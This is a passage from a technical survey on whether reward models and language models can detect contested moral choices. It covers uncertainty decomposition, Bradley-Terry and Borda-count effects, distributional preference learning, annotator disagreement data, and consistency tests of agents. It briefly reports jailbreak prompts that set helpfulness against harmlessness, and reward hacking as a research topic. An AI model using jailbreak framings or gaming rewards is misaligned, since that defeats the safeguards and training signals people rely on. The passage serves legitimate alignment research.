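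Reward models in an ensemble are also prone to the same mistakes because they often share most of their parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained several output heads on top of one language model and found that they scored the same responses differently, which it attributes partly to limited data. The heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, while the full model takes up more than nine gigabytes. If the shared features don't represent whose messages an assistant is summarising, every head will miss that difference, just as the CoinRun agent's features apparently left out the coin.

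Asking one language model the same question several times has a similar weakness. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models given an underspecified question often settle on one interpretation and answer it consistently, so the measured uncertainty is low. Some models did better when asked to state their uncertainty in words.

Larger models can make the epistemic signal weaker. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. As the classifiers grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20 per cent. The epistemic score is meant to detect classes that the classifiers have never seen, but the aleatoric score was often better at detecting them.

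Part of the reason is arithmetic. If ten models are all completely certain and agree, the information gain is 0. If one predicts the opposite, it rises to 0.47 bits, and no value in between is possible while every model remains certain. Christensen and colleagues show that the two quantities constrain each other whenever the average remaining entropy is no more than 1/N bits for N models. For ten models the limit is 0.1 bits, and the row where all ten predict 99 per cent falls below it. A larger ensemble reduces this problem but takes more computing power.

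### Predicting disagreement about new choices

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures lack of data by the spread across an ensemble and, separately, lack of agreement by the variation between several human annotations of the same action. The second method measures disagreement directly, but only for actions that people have already annotated. For a new action, a system has to guess how people would judge it.

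For engineered servants, the nearest data might be votes on human slavery, which would be almost unanimous. All ten models could then predict that 99 per cent of people will object, and total entropy and information gain would be as low as they were for the poison. Unlike the poison prediction, which would be justified, this one would rest on a comparison with human slavery that people might reject.

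In facial expression recognition, annotators often disagree about which emotion a face shows, and a system may also receive images unlike its training data. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) found that disputed faces mostly had high aleatoric scores and unfamiliar inputs mostly had high epistemic scores. But the epistemic score also rose with annotator disagreement (a correlation of 0.586, compared with 0.657 for the aleatoric score), so the separation was useful but far from complete. Faces are also an easier test than new moral questions because the researchers had votes on many similar examples.

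Training on labels for annotator disagreement makes a large difference. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.785 for its aleatoric score when training includes them. Without any annotator labels, the correlation falls to 0.523 for its best alternative and 0.356 for a simpler baseline.

Tests on reward models are less encouraging. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they largely agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label. Such models would give a low remaining entropy for a contested choice.

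*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared several ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty in reward models, including ensembles. No method was consistently best, and the starting model and its size mattered most. The paper's ranking gives a method a higher score for confidence when the reward model matches the recorded preference, and a lower score for confidence when it doesn't. This is reasonable if the uncertainty is about a single correct reward. But when people disagree about a comparison, a method could score well for being confident in whichever answer the dataset happened to record.

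### Careless answers

Even a perfect prediction of how people will answer doesn't explain why their answers differ. If everyone approves of an option but annotators click at random one time in five, on average 10 per cent of the recorded answers will be wrong and the entropy will be about 0.47 bits. If they always click at random, the entropy will be 1 bit, the same as for the evenly divided votes about the dying mother.

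The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates labelling mistakes from cases with more than one valid answer, such as a detailed reply that one user likes and another finds too long. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that annotators may differ because they read an ambiguous text differently or because they hold different values. A clearer question may remove differences in reading but won't remove differences in values.

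*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common method that gives each annotator a parameter for how reliably they choose the better option. This can identify people who click at random. But suppose seven annotators in ten always side with the parent who wants the summary and three always side with the teenager. A model with one shared reward will probably treat the three as unreliable, although each is consistent.

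Asking the same people again would help tell these cases apart. An annotator who clicked at random will often change their answer, while one with a firm view will usually repeat it. To do this, developers need to know who gave each answer.

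## How preference data hides contested questions

Developers often discard the record of who gave each answer, and sometimes the disputed answers too. HelpSteer2 is a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. According to *Diverging Preferences*, its original release left out the items on which annotators disagreed most. A reward model trained on that release would learn only from the easier items.

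Even when a dataset keeps every vote, the usual way of training a reward model can hide a dispute, because it merges the votes into one score per response.

### Two kinds of tie

Most reward models learn from *pairwise comparisons*. An annotator sees a request with two responses, a and b, and picks the better one. The model gives each response a score r, and the *Bradley-Terry formula* turns the two scores into the probability that a person picks a:

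P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Brown and Young used the same formula for their maze agents. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all recorded comparisons. If a fraction p of annotators pick a, and nothing else constrains the scores of these two responses, the sum is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(p / (1 − p)). That gap is about 2.2 if 90 per cent pick a, 0.41 if 60 per cent do, and 0 if the vote is even.

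Suppose an AI can either summarise the teenager's messages for the parent or decline. In one town, nobody minds much either way, so people pick roughly at random. In another, half the residents think a parent is entitled to the summary and the other half think providing it would be a serious betrayal. Both towns split their votes evenly, so the two responses get equal scores in each.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per annotator can never separate these situations. Two linked comparisons from each annotator can separate them under fairly mild conditions, for the same reason that asking people again helps to identify careless answers. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

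### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains an assistant to help high-school students apply to college, and asks its customers which responses they prefer. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money. Here the hidden context is the annotator's income, but it could also be the time of year, the instructions the annotator received, or a lapse of attention.

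In the formal model, option a has utility u(a, z) in context z. The annotator picks a over b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), and picks at random if they are equal. The learner does not observe z, so even with unlimited data it can learn only p(a, b), the overall share of comparisons between a and b that a wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting then ranks the options by their *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

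BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all options b.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives a short proof. At the lowest possible loss, a tiny change to r(a) makes no difference, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) is zero. Working out that derivative gives

BC(a) = the average of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) over all options b.

The right-hand side increases with r(a), so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every option any score. Real models are more restricted, and the survey describes a result showing that some of them can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better.

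*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Each cell below shows how many people prefer the colour on the left to the colour at the top.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Blue** | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
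| **Green** | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* notes that red wins even though three of the five people like blue best. If we remove green, which is nobody's favourite, blue beats red by three votes to two. A reward model's ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developers happened to include.

Which option ranks first can also depend on how developers store the votes. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to the survey, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests and red wins one, so blue now comes first. Under either rule, the scores do not show that the group was divided.

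Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that annotators who understand the rule may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue best pretend to like red least, the totals become six for blue, five for green and four for red, so blue wins. The data would then show more dislike of red than anyone feels.

The Borda count has some merit for choosing a response, since it favours options that most people find acceptable and ranks polarising ones lower. But a compromise that nobody loves can get the same score as a response that everyone likes moderately, and a system that receives only the score cannot distinguish them.

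### A contested option that looks mediocre

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theorem on an artificial problem where the right answer is known. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the hidden context z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a is below 0.8, option a is worth a to everyone. If a is 0.8 or more, it is worth 2a to people with z = 1 and nothing to people with z = 0.

Option 0.7 is worth 0.7 to everyone, so it always beats the 70 per cent of options below it and loses to those between 0.7 and 0.8. The remaining 20 per cent are worth nothing to half the annotators, so option 0.7 beats them half the time. Its Borda count is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

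Option 0.9 is worth 1.8 to half the annotators and nothing to the rest, so its average utility is 0.9. The first group prefers it to 90 per cent of the options. The second group prefers everything below 0.8 to it and rates everything above 0.8 the same, so with ties counted as half a win, it wins 10 per cent of the time. Its Borda count is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5.

| Option | Utility if z = 0 | Utility if z = 1 | Average utility | Borda count |
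|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **0.7** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **0.9** | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The fitted model ranks option 0.7 above option 0.9, although 0.9 has the higher average. In the experiment, the learned scores closely followed the Borda counts. Options 0.4 and 0.9 both have a Borda count of 0.5, so an option that everyone finds mediocre gets nearly the same score as one that half the people love and half find worthless.

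A better algorithm could not recover average utilities from comparisons alone. Suppose 80 per cent of students lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the Pell Grant and 20 per cent gain 100. Mentioning it has an average utility of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 1 = 19.2. If the 20 per cent gain only 1 unit, the average is −0.6. In both cases, students vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it, so an algorithm that receives only votes must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited data.

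They also describe conditions under which ordinary fitting works. If hidden context adds independent random noise of the same kind to every option, the scores rank the options by average utility. Careless clicking might be roughly like this. A dispute over values usually isn't, because it affects a few options a lot and most hardly at all.

### Learning a spread as well as a score

*Distributional preference learning* (DPL) gives each option a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In the mean-and-variance version, the model predicts an average μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a). When an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is

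−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A categorical version gives a probability to each of several fixed utility levels, so it can represent two separate camps.

The spread is meant to capture hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

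r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²).

An r² of 1 means that the response alone accounts for all the variation in utility. The experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. On the combined data, where the model had no information about which instructions the annotators had followed, r² fell to 0.53.

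The categorical version showed the same pattern at a different level, with r² values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. An r² of 0.53 is therefore informative only when compared with other values from the same version. The test also used a large piece of hidden context known to the researchers in advance. It shows that DPL can detect that a dataset mixes two standards, which is easier than finding the individual questions that divide people.

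The spread helped avoid some bad responses. Certain *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful replies from a chatbot, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1 per cent of the jailbreak prompts. The categorical DPL model did so for 13.4 per cent when the researchers judged each reply by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted utilities. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. This caution suits jailbreaks, where refusing is usually fine, but is less suitable for the dying mother's request, where refusing takes a side.

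Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a weakness in the mean-and-variance version in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. If two responses have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the model predicts that 76 per cent of people will prefer the first. It predicts the same for averages of 10 and 0 and standard deviations of 10. A single multiplier for the whole dataset would cancel out of r². However, annotators compare only responses to the same request, so a different multiplier for each request would fit the data equally well. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show which requests have the widest spread of opinion.

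Fang and colleagues fix this by adding two rough labels, or *anchors*, to each response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing the low threshold τ₁ and the high threshold τ₂, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and μ = τ₁ + σΦ⁻¹(q₁).

With thresholds at −1 and 1, if 84 per cent of people rate a response above the low threshold and 16 per cent rate it above the high one, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. If the figures are 60 and 40 per cent, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4. Most people in the second case consider the response either bad or very good, and this wider spread would distinguish the divided town from the indifferent one.

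The experiments do not quite test this, because the anchors came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, not from groups of people. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small reward model trained on one dataset scored 80.4 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 71.7 per cent for Bradley-Terry. Some of that gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. On a second test, the anchored model scored slightly lower, at 58.2 per cent against 59.3. Neither test measures whether the predicted spread matches how much people disagree.

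### What annotators disagree about

Even a model that predicted disagreement perfectly would mostly find disagreements that have little to do with morality, at least in ordinary chatbot data. *Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed on about 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by hand into ten causes in four classes. One disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

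| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| **Style** | Length | 38% | 44% |
| **Style** | Format | 20% | 32% |
| **Style** | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| **Style** | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals** | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusals** | What the system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| **Refusals** | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
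| **Refusals** | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| **Errors** | Mistakes and invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Style or an underspecified request contributed to over 75 per cent of the disagreements between annotators. For example, when a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, annotators disagreed about whether the reply should be 356 or 53 words long. A request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet was closer to a moral dispute. One response suggested some methods, and the other rejected the idea.

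Disagreements over safety, over whether to comply or refuse, and between two ways of refusing account for at most 41 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 4 per cent in HelpSteer2, even if these categories never overlap. Many of them concern the wording of a refusal. A system that consulted people about every divided comparison would mostly ask them about length and layout. The moral share would presumably be much higher in a dataset of dilemmas, but moral disagreement does not prove that a question is unsettled.

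*Diverging Preferences* also tested whether reward models can identify response pairs that sharply divide people. For models that give each response a single score, the researchers treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement. This method had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. DPL's mean-and-variance model reached 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. The researchers' own version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly each annotator preferred a response, reached 0.615 and 0.582.

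The best result, 0.648, came from a model that predicted how many people would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It treated a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 were likely. Its advantage may come from learning from ratings, which, like the anchors, contain information that comparisons leave out. Given one pair that people disagreed on and one that they agreed on, it would still rank the two wrongly about 35 per cent of the time.

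A high threshold might pick out more serious disputes. The researchers ran this model on WildBench, a collection of real requests to chatbots, and read the 50 requests it scored as most divisive. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. That choice was a cause of only 4 per cent of the disagreements in HelpSteer2, the dataset used to train the model. However, the two collections contain different requests, and the researchers classified the 50 themselves, without collecting votes on them.

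### What three votes conceal

Many datasets have only three or four votes per item, which is too few to show whether people are divided. If a share p of the population favours one option, the probability that n randomly chosen annotators all agree is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a question splits people 60 to 40, three annotators will all agree 28 per cent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28), making the question look unanimous.

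| True split | 3 annotators all agree | 5 all agree | 10 all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 60 to 40 | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 80 to 20 | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 95 to 5 | 86% | 77% | 60% |

The majority label is unreliable too. On the question that splits people 60 to 40, at least two of the three annotators choose the minority answer 35 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on majority labels would then learn the less popular answer, and nothing in those labels would reveal the error.

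Using only a few annotators can also make a question look contested when most people agree on it. With three annotators, a question that splits people 95 to 5 produces a two-to-one vote about 14 per cent of the time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions split people 60 to 40 and the other 900 split them 95 to 5. About 72 of the first group and 128 of the second will get split votes. Only 36 per cent of those 200 or so questions come from the 60-to-40 group, and the other 28 questions in that group look unanimous.

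*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied labels that separate hate speech from merely offensive posts, and suggests that majority voting makes models overconfident where values differ. It acknowledges that the dissenting annotator in a two-to-one vote may have misread the post, and that its evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently people judged harmful content within the same theme. Most were more consistent than chance, but they did not divide neatly into reliable and unreliable annotators, so removing a few bad annotators would not remove the inconsistency.

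More votes per item would help, but a model can also pool a few votes on each of many items. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a model learns the fraction of votes for each option. With n votes, the recorded fraction has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share. For three votes on a 60 to 40 question, it typically misses the true share by about 28 percentage points. But on average, this error adds the same amount to the loss of every model being compared, so it does not change which model is best. With enough similar items, a model could learn that people split 60 to 40 on requests to read a teenager's messages, even if no single item has more than three votes. This works less well for questions that rarely appear in the data, and a novel moral choice may have no similar items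 to learn from.

### Reward models that keep the division

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues replace the single reward model with an ensemble trained to match annotators' votes. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer one response to another, the models that score it higher should have 60 per cent of the total weight. Disagreement within this ensemble is meant to show that people disagree, whereas in an ordinary ensemble it is meant to show a lack of data. A developer therefore has to know how an ensemble was trained before interpreting its disagreement.

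The researchers add one member at a time, training each new member on the errors the others leave. On four datasets, two to four members were enough to match vote shares better than any model that always predicts the majority's choice with certainty. That is a fairly weak baseline, since a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares can also predict a share such as 60 per cent. The ensemble's real advantage is that each member has its own consistent ranking, so a system could show the user several points of view.

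Those points of view need not belong to real groups. Suppose half the annotators approve of reading a teenager's messages and half approve of tracking the teenager's phone. The same people may approve of both, or each half may approve of only one. No method can distinguish these cases without data on how each annotator voted. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same vote shares. They also caution that matching the public's division may be the wrong aim on highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

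Other researchers keep the annotator identities or context that most datasets discard. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each annotator their own weights on them. If three annotators in ten always side with the teenager, their weights could show that they are a consistent minority rather than unreliable. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, uses recorded features of the situation to choose between several sets of priorities. It was tested on a synthetic population and can only account for context that was recorded.

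The shape of the predicted distribution may also help identify camps. If half the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, a normal distribution fitted to their ratings peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often form separate clusters, and its model can predict distributions with several peaks. The model did so more often for responses that people disagreed about more. Multiple peaks are therefore a promising signal of a contested question, although they could equally come from a disagreement about how long a response should be.

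Even when a reward model accurately represents how divided people are, the assistant trained on it can lose that division. In the standard method, if nothing limits what the assistant can learn, the final probability of each response is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training follows the reward. If two responses start out equally likely and people prefer the first by 60 to 40, the first response's reward is about 0.41 higher. The trained assistant then gives the first response 60 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 98 per cent of the time if β is 10.

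*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids the single reward. It looks for a mix of responses that does at least as well as any alternative in head-to-head votes. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons, this has close to the best possible guarantee against large losses of average utility. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the assistant varies its response. But if 51 per cent prefer the summary and 49 per cent prefer declining, and there are no other options, it always writes the summary.

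*Hidden Consensus* argues that a method can take account of diverse preferences and still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. If developers want an assistant to consult someone about a contested request, they need to make it do so when disagreement is predicted, before it settles on a response. They also need to check that the disagreement is about values and not the length of the reply.

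## Whether language models recognise contested choices

A general language model might not need a separate reward model to predict disagreement. Its training text includes long arguments about topics such as assisted dying and parents' rights, so it might be able to predict from a request alone that people would disagree. To test this, researchers need choices labelled as contested or uncontested, and a model behaviour that counts as recognising the difference.

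MoralChoice, the 2023 survey that includes the pedestrian and the dying mother, bases its scenarios on ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". About half are low-ambiguity scenarios, which pair an acceptable action with one that breaks a rule, and the rest are high-ambiguity scenarios, which offer two potentially bad actions. Scherrer and colleagues had annotators vote on the better action in the low-ambiguity scenarios but not in the high-ambiguity ones.

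The researchers discarded the low-ambiguity drafts that annotators found ambiguous, so the labels separate easy cases from hard dilemmas, with little in between. Different language models also helped to write the two sets, so a detector might tell the sets apart partly by style.

### Measuring a model's uncertainty

Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario to 28 models in six versions, combining three question formats with both orders of the two actions. They sampled five answers per version for clear scenarios and ten for ambiguous ones. They measured a model's uncertainty as the entropy of its overall split between the two actions, which is 0.72 bits for an 80-20 split and 1 bit for an even one.

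A model can reach 1 bit of entropy in two ways. It may choose each action half the time in every version, or it may always choose the first action in three versions and always the second in the other three. Only the first model is uncertain about the scenario as presented. The second is certain each time, but its answer depends on how the question is asked. The researchers distinguished the two cases by also measuring the entropy within each version and averaging it across versions. The calculation is the same as for an ensemble, with versions of the question in place of models.

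Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. This uncertainty may not show that they recognised contested choices, because some of the smallest models were uncertain about the clear scenarios too. Three small OpenAI models gave different answers when the format or the order of the options changed. Small models from Google and the BigScience project answered more consistently across versions of a question but were unsure of their answer to each version. A model can therefore be uncertain because it is weak, whether or not people disagree about the choice.

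Seven models showed clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, with an average entropy of about 0.7 bits. Six were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the seventh was an open model from Google. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and PaLM 2 agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four refused the dying mother and favoured continuing a revolution that might free many people but would get others imprisoned or killed.

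Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models their shared leanings, but did not test this. If they are right, the training that makes a model more useful can also remove the uncertainty that would have shown a choice was contested. All 28 models are long out of date, so the survey is better evidence about how to measure uncertainty than about what current models do.

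The survey also removed refusals, a possible sign that a model recognises a contested choice. Some models at first refused to answer a few scenarios, so the researchers told them not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. They excluded any invalid answers that remained, and recorded a probability of 0.5 if a model gave no valid answer to a version. A forced choice between two actions cannot show whether a model would have refused because it detected a dispute or only because its developer trained it to avoid moral topics.

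### Verdicts that change with the wording

Uncertainty can mark contested choices only if it stays low on clear ones when nothing relevant has changed. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* Before each MoralChoice scenario, they put a short passage describing something like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from their usual duties. The models were GPT-4.1 and small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

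Unpleasant passages generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed the moral rule. The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, where the probability of that action fell by over 30 per cent on average in the clear scenarios. However, pleasant and neutral passages also lowered the probability for this model, so part of the fall came from adding a passage of any kind. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by just over 10 per cent on average in the worst-affected model. Pictures had much weaker effects. GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant shift on two other collections of moral judgements.

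Letting a model reason before answering reduced but did not eliminate the effect on clear scenarios, and instructions to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. In one case, Qwen's written reasoning included the possibility that the user might be in a bad mood and how this would affect the user's decision. Qwen was predicting what the user would do, although the test was meant to measure what the user should do. Some of the effect may therefore come from models misinterpreting the question.

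Even so, a detector that relied on entropy would misclassify some settled choices as contested. Suppose a model chooses the right action in a clear scenario 95 per cent of the time, but only 65 per cent of the time after reading about a bad smell. The entropy of its choices rises from 0.29 to 0.93 bits, even though the right action is still clear.

The problem is not limited to small models. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as agents in three simulated jobs:

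- An agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer wants it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for approval.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost.
- A customer of a financial service asks how it uses their data. The agent can answer directly or, as its instructions prefer, link to the privacy policy.

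The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings with the same facts and at five levels of stakes. For example, the leak ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each model 100 times on every combination.

For eight of the nine models, changing only the wording shifted how often the agent took the measured action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one of the three dilemmas. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are each model's worst results, and the sample of dilemmas is small. Still, a model with a 99-point shift almost always takes the action under one wording and almost never under another, so a developer who tested only one of them would find no sign of doubt.

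### Noticing that a dilemma is over

Libert and colleagues also wrote versions in which new information resolves the dilemma. In the chemical leak, for instance, a manager authorises the intervention, so everyone involved now agrees on what the agent should do. The researchers score these versions as

P = 2c − 1,

where c is the share of runs in which the agent takes the agreed option. A perfect agent scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0.

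In the financial dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43, which means it was right about 72 per cent of the time. It had consistently preferred to answer the customer directly, and it sometimes still chose this after the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 on the resolved versions of the same dilemma, although its choices had been inconsistent when the dilemma was open.

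The overall score in the study rewards consistency. One of its parts is decisiveness,

D = 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p),

where p is how often the agent takes the measured action at each level of stakes. D is 1 if the agent always makes the same choice at a given level and 0 if it chooses each option half the time. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall average of the nine models, at 0.53, and Kimi K2.6 had the highest, at 0.75.

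Consistency is a poor measure of whether a model recognises a contested choice, though it is a sensible requirement for an agent that people rely on. In the financial dilemma, GPT-5.4's choices varied while the question was open and were correct once it was resolved. Running the model many times could therefore have revealed which situation it was in, which would have been harder with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a single run would not show the difference, and GPT-5.4's choices also varied with the wording, so the variation is not evidence that it recognised a dispute. An agent that always waits for a person also counts as decisive, even if it would wait just as often over a trivial matter.

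### Listing considerations and reaching a verdict

Zhu and Lazar (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They reanalysed MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote marking criteria, usually 10 to 30 per case. A criterion might be that the analysis considers everyone affected. Leading models satisfy only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria when they write an open-ended analysis.

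Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair, because an analysis does not have to mention everything its writer could have thought of. They therefore asked the models to write marking criteria, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' criteria, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 83.6 per cent. Even Llama 3.2 3B's covered 81.2 per cent, although its open-ended analyses scored only 54.4.

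Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only the model made and 2,542 that only the philosopher made. But 2,559 of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as suggestions of concrete steps, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this advice may not count as a moral consideration. If we remove that category from both counts, the ratio of model-only to philosopher-only points falls from about 2.3 to 1.6.

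The criteria may also partly explain the low scores. MoReBench told its philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would satisfy, but Zhu and Lazar judged 44 per cent of them too specific. Rewriting these raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the 13 models. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the increase, since every model gained 16.8 to 20.8 points. However, making a test easier also raises every model's score, so the scores alone cannot show how much of the gain came from correcting unfair criteria.

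Some of the same models produced both the favourable and the unfavourable results, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Llama 3.2 3B covered four fifths of the philosophers' content, yet irrelevant passages affected it more than they affected any other model that Shaw and colleagues tested. GPT-5.4 wrote some of the best criteria but had the lowest average score for consistent action. The most likely explanation is that listing considerations is easier for these models than reaching a stable verdict. Zhu and Lazar accept that irrelevant framing can still influence a model that writes good criteria.

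A model that lists considerations well has part of what it needs to recognise a contested choice. But every MoReBench case is a dilemma, so the model never has to work out whether it is facing one. Clear choices also have considerations on both sides. The driver approaching the pedestrian may be late for work, which a model could list as a reason not to stop. To recognise that this choice is uncontested, the model has to judge that hardly anyone would think being late justifies hitting someone.

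### Disagreement between models

A developer could instead give the same request to several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The models would be finished products, often from different companies, unlike ensembles that researchers train to differ.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

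For each request, a language model wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 for answers that strongly oppose the value to 6 for answers that strongly favour it. It then placed all 12 answers on both scales. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations. For example, if answers from five models score 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1 on one value and all score 3 on the other, the disagreement score is about 2.4. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high.

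Five of the models came from OpenAI, which publishes a *model spec*, a document of rules and principles for how its models should behave. Three language models judged whether each answer complied with the spec, and the researchers flagged an answer if a majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

| | Random requests | Requests with high disagreement among OpenAI's models |
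|---|---|---|
| **No answer flagged** | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| **At least one answer flagged** | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| **All five answers flagged** | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Cases where all five answers were flagged were 4.6 times as common when the models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues treat this outcome as a likely sign that the spec is at fault. If the answers are very different and none complies, the rules may conflict. For example, under the spec, a model should assume users have good intentions but also avoid giving dangerous help. There may then be no fully compliant answer to a request that could come from either a researcher or a criminal.

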